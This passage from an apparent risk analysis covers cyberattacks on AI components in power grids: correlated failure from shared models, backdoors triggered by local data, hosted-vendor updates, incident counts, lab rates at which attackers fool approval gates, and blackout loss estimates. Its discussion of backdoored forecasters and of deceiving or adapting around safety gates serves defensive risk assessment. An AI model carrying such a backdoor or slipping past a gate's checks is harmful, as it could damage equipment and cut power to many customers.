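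Sharing an AI supplier affects how many utilities fail at once more than it affects the average number of failures. Suppose 20 utilities each face a 2 per cent chance a year that an attacker compromises their model. The expected number of affected utilities is 0.4 a year, whether they use one model or twenty. If they use twenty independent models, the chance that five or more fail in the same year is about 1 in 26,000. If they share one model that fails everywhere at once, the chance that all 20 fail together is 1 in 50. Grid operators keep reserves for a limited loss, so they can cope with many separate failures more easily than with one large one.

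Utilities that share a model still feed it different readings, give it different permissions and check its output in different ways. A backdoor that responds to a pattern in local data may need a separate trigger at each site. But when a vendor hosts the model, a single change on the vendor's side can reach every customer without any of them installing anything.

Other industries have already had failures of this kind. Ginter and colleagues report that in 2025, ransomware disabled a check-in system that Collins Aerospace supplies to many airports, and some had cancellations and delays for up to 16 days. They also describe attacks on Russia's system for certifying animal products. Some meat plants switched to paper certificates, but others had automated so much that they had no manual fallback and stopped production. Model-sharing sites are a possible weak point for AI. Center for AI Safety's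 *AI is assisting cyberattacks* reports that OpenAI and outside researchers have published investigations into the 2026 attack on one of these sites, Hugging Face. There is no known evidence that the attack altered a model used in energy.

The supermarket attacks show that central security teams may not control the shared equipment. At the Swedish chain ICA, all 23 affected stores had refrigeration connected outside the company's managed network, according to TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators*. Forescout counted 12,976 internet-exposed refrigeration services in 99 countries. The title of ITPro's *A freezer should never accept an instruction to heat to 50°C* suggests that devices should enforce a fixed limit, no matter who sends the command. A similar limit on how fast an inverter can change its output would help against both a hijacked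 vendor and a faulty AI model.

Buying from several suppliers also reduces shared dependence on any one of them, but each product needs its own tests, contract and trained staff, which small utilities can't easily afford. They could instead ask a vendor to release updates to a few customers at a time, so that visible faults appear before everyone has the new version, though a hidden backdoor could still reach every customer.

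### Counts of attacks and what they leave out

Ginter and colleagues count 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. The count includes attacks on office computers that interrupted production, such as the ransomware that closed Jaguar Land Rover's British factories for more than a month. Only seven of the 57 were in oil and gas, water, electric power, or metals and mining. The Polish attack of December 2025 isn't in the total because power and heat continued to flow.

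Peterson (2026), in *Number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025*, notes that ransomware accounted for 23 of the attacks, down from 45 a year earlier. According to the report, attacks by states and activists combined doubled from 7 to 14. Peterson shows that attacks by states fell from 6 to 3 while those by activists rose from 1 to 11, and considers these numbers too small for percentages to be useful.

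In the United States, NERC received one cyber incident report for 2025, the fewest on record, according to RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026). That count covers only incidents reportable under one CIP standard. Smaller companies can fall below reporting thresholds, and a security adviser quoted in TechRadar's *How did Iran manage to knock a UK power generator offline* warns that governments may underestimate attacks on them. Fitzsimmons said in March 2026 that the US had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid, but that hackers were probably already waiting inside the office networks of critical infrastructure.

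Ginter and colleagues doubt that victims are hiding many serious incidents, because people notice blackouts. They cite a survey of 330 industrial respondents in which only about ten reported an incident that degraded or stopped an engineering system in the previous year, including accidents by staff. This reasoning works for blackouts, but people are less likely to notice a compromised forecasting model that makes a utility's electricity slightly more expensive. Even among attacks with known physical effects, 65 per cent of the public reports in 2025 lacked enough detail to show how the attack had interrupted operations.

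No confirmed attack on a learned component in a working energy system had become public by early December 2026. Ginter and colleagues state that there were no public reports of truly independent AI attacks on industrial automation, but this concerns attacks by AI, so it doesn't settle whether learned components have been attacked. The lack of public cases is good evidence that attacks on learned components aren't a common cause of visible outages. It is weak evidence that nobody has tried one, and it provides little evidence about components that utilities have not yet put in charge of equipment.

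There also seems to be no published count of learned components that act without human approval. CSIS's overview *AI for the Grid* (September 2025) mainly describes forecasting and prediction, and most of the language-model agents now in service advise people. Swissgrid's autopilot and the dispatch agent in Xinchang are exceptions. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes human operators as a non-digital barrier between attackers and physical effects, and as helpful during recovery. Each component that acts alone removes some of that barrier, so today's incident counts will become a poorer guide to risk as more of these components enter service.

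### From laboratory rates to real risk

A high success rate in an experiment usually begins with an attacker who has already done the hard part. The yearly chance of harm from one kind of attack is roughly

P(attempt) × P(access | attempt) × P(deception | access) × P(damage | deception)

where each factor after the first is the chance of that step once the previous one has happened. Xia's finding that an ordinary gate approved 95 per cent of unsafe requests estimates only the third factor, for an attacker who already controls the solar plants' data.

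Suppose, for illustration, that the other factors are 2 per cent, 10 per cent and 20 per cent. The chance of harm is then about 1 in 2,600 a year, or about 1 in 81,000 with the independent gate, which approved 3.1 per cent. Nobody has measured these factors, so neither result is a forecast. The thirtyfold difference between the two gates is more reliable because it doesn't depend on those factors, but it assumes that attackers don't adapt to the better gate. In Xia's later tests they did adapt, and the difference shrank.

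Laboratory rates can also be too low, because a real attacker may get many attempts or think of a method the researchers did not. The last factor, the step from a wrong decision to physical damage, is the least studied for most learned components. *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems*, a review of the field, includes how model errors translate into consequences for the power system among its four main questions.

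### Estimates of the losses

Published loss figures describe very different events. GovAI started from a loss of $100 billion and worked out how large a blackout would cause it. Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout* reports a scenario from Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models attackers who use AI, including a state that wants a limited but costly blackout. Dragos and the professional-services firm Marsh McLennan estimated industrial cyber losses across the whole economy.

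| Estimate | Assumed event | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI | About 100 million people in the US lose power for roughly a week | $100 billion in economic damage, fixed in advance |
| Lloyd's and Cambridge, 2015 | Malware damages 50 generators, and 93 million people in 15 states and Washington DC lose power | Potentially more than $70 billion in insurance claims |
| *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* | An attack cuts off 3–5 GW of demand and about 1 million customers | Billions of dollars in direct losses, as the attacker's aim |
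| Dragos and Marsh McLennan | A year of industrial cyber losses with a 0.4 per cent chance of occurring, in all industries worldwide | $329.5 billion |

In GovAI's scenario, 100 million people lose power for a week, at a cost of about $143 per person per day. GovAI calls this four orders of magnitude more disruption than any grid cyberattack on record, and a rough comparison with the 2015 attack in Ukraine supports that. The Ukrainian attack cut off about 250,000 people for up to six hours, or at most 1.5 million person-hours without power. The scenario comes to 16.8 billion person-hours, about 11,000 times as many.

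The largest figure, $329.5 billion, is also the easiest to misread. It is for an event expected once in 250 years, which has a 0.4 per cent chance of happening in any one year and about a 4 per cent chance over ten years. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the figure includes supply-chain effects and that more than $172 billion of it is business interruption. Daily Security Review's *Financial Impact From Severe OT Events Could Top $300B* gives much lower averages from the same study, $12.7 billion for annual global risk and $31 billion for aggregated risk over 12 months. The model uses only ten years of breach and insurance data, so its estimate for a 250-year event is an extrapolation. Dragos also sells protection against such losses.

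These figures don't separate losses caused through AI components from other losses, so they can't be used to estimate losses from a backdoored forecaster or a hijacked agent. GovAI's analysis is more useful on what limits attackers. It found no single technical obstacle to a $100 billion attack. The main constraint was organising people with different skills to attack dozens or hundreds of targets. Attacks causing $10 billion in damage looked considerably easier. A model or cloud service that controlled equipment at hundreds of sites could reduce the number of separate targets an attacker has to reach. To keep the power off for a week, the attacker would still have to stop operators from disconnecting the service and running the equipment without it.
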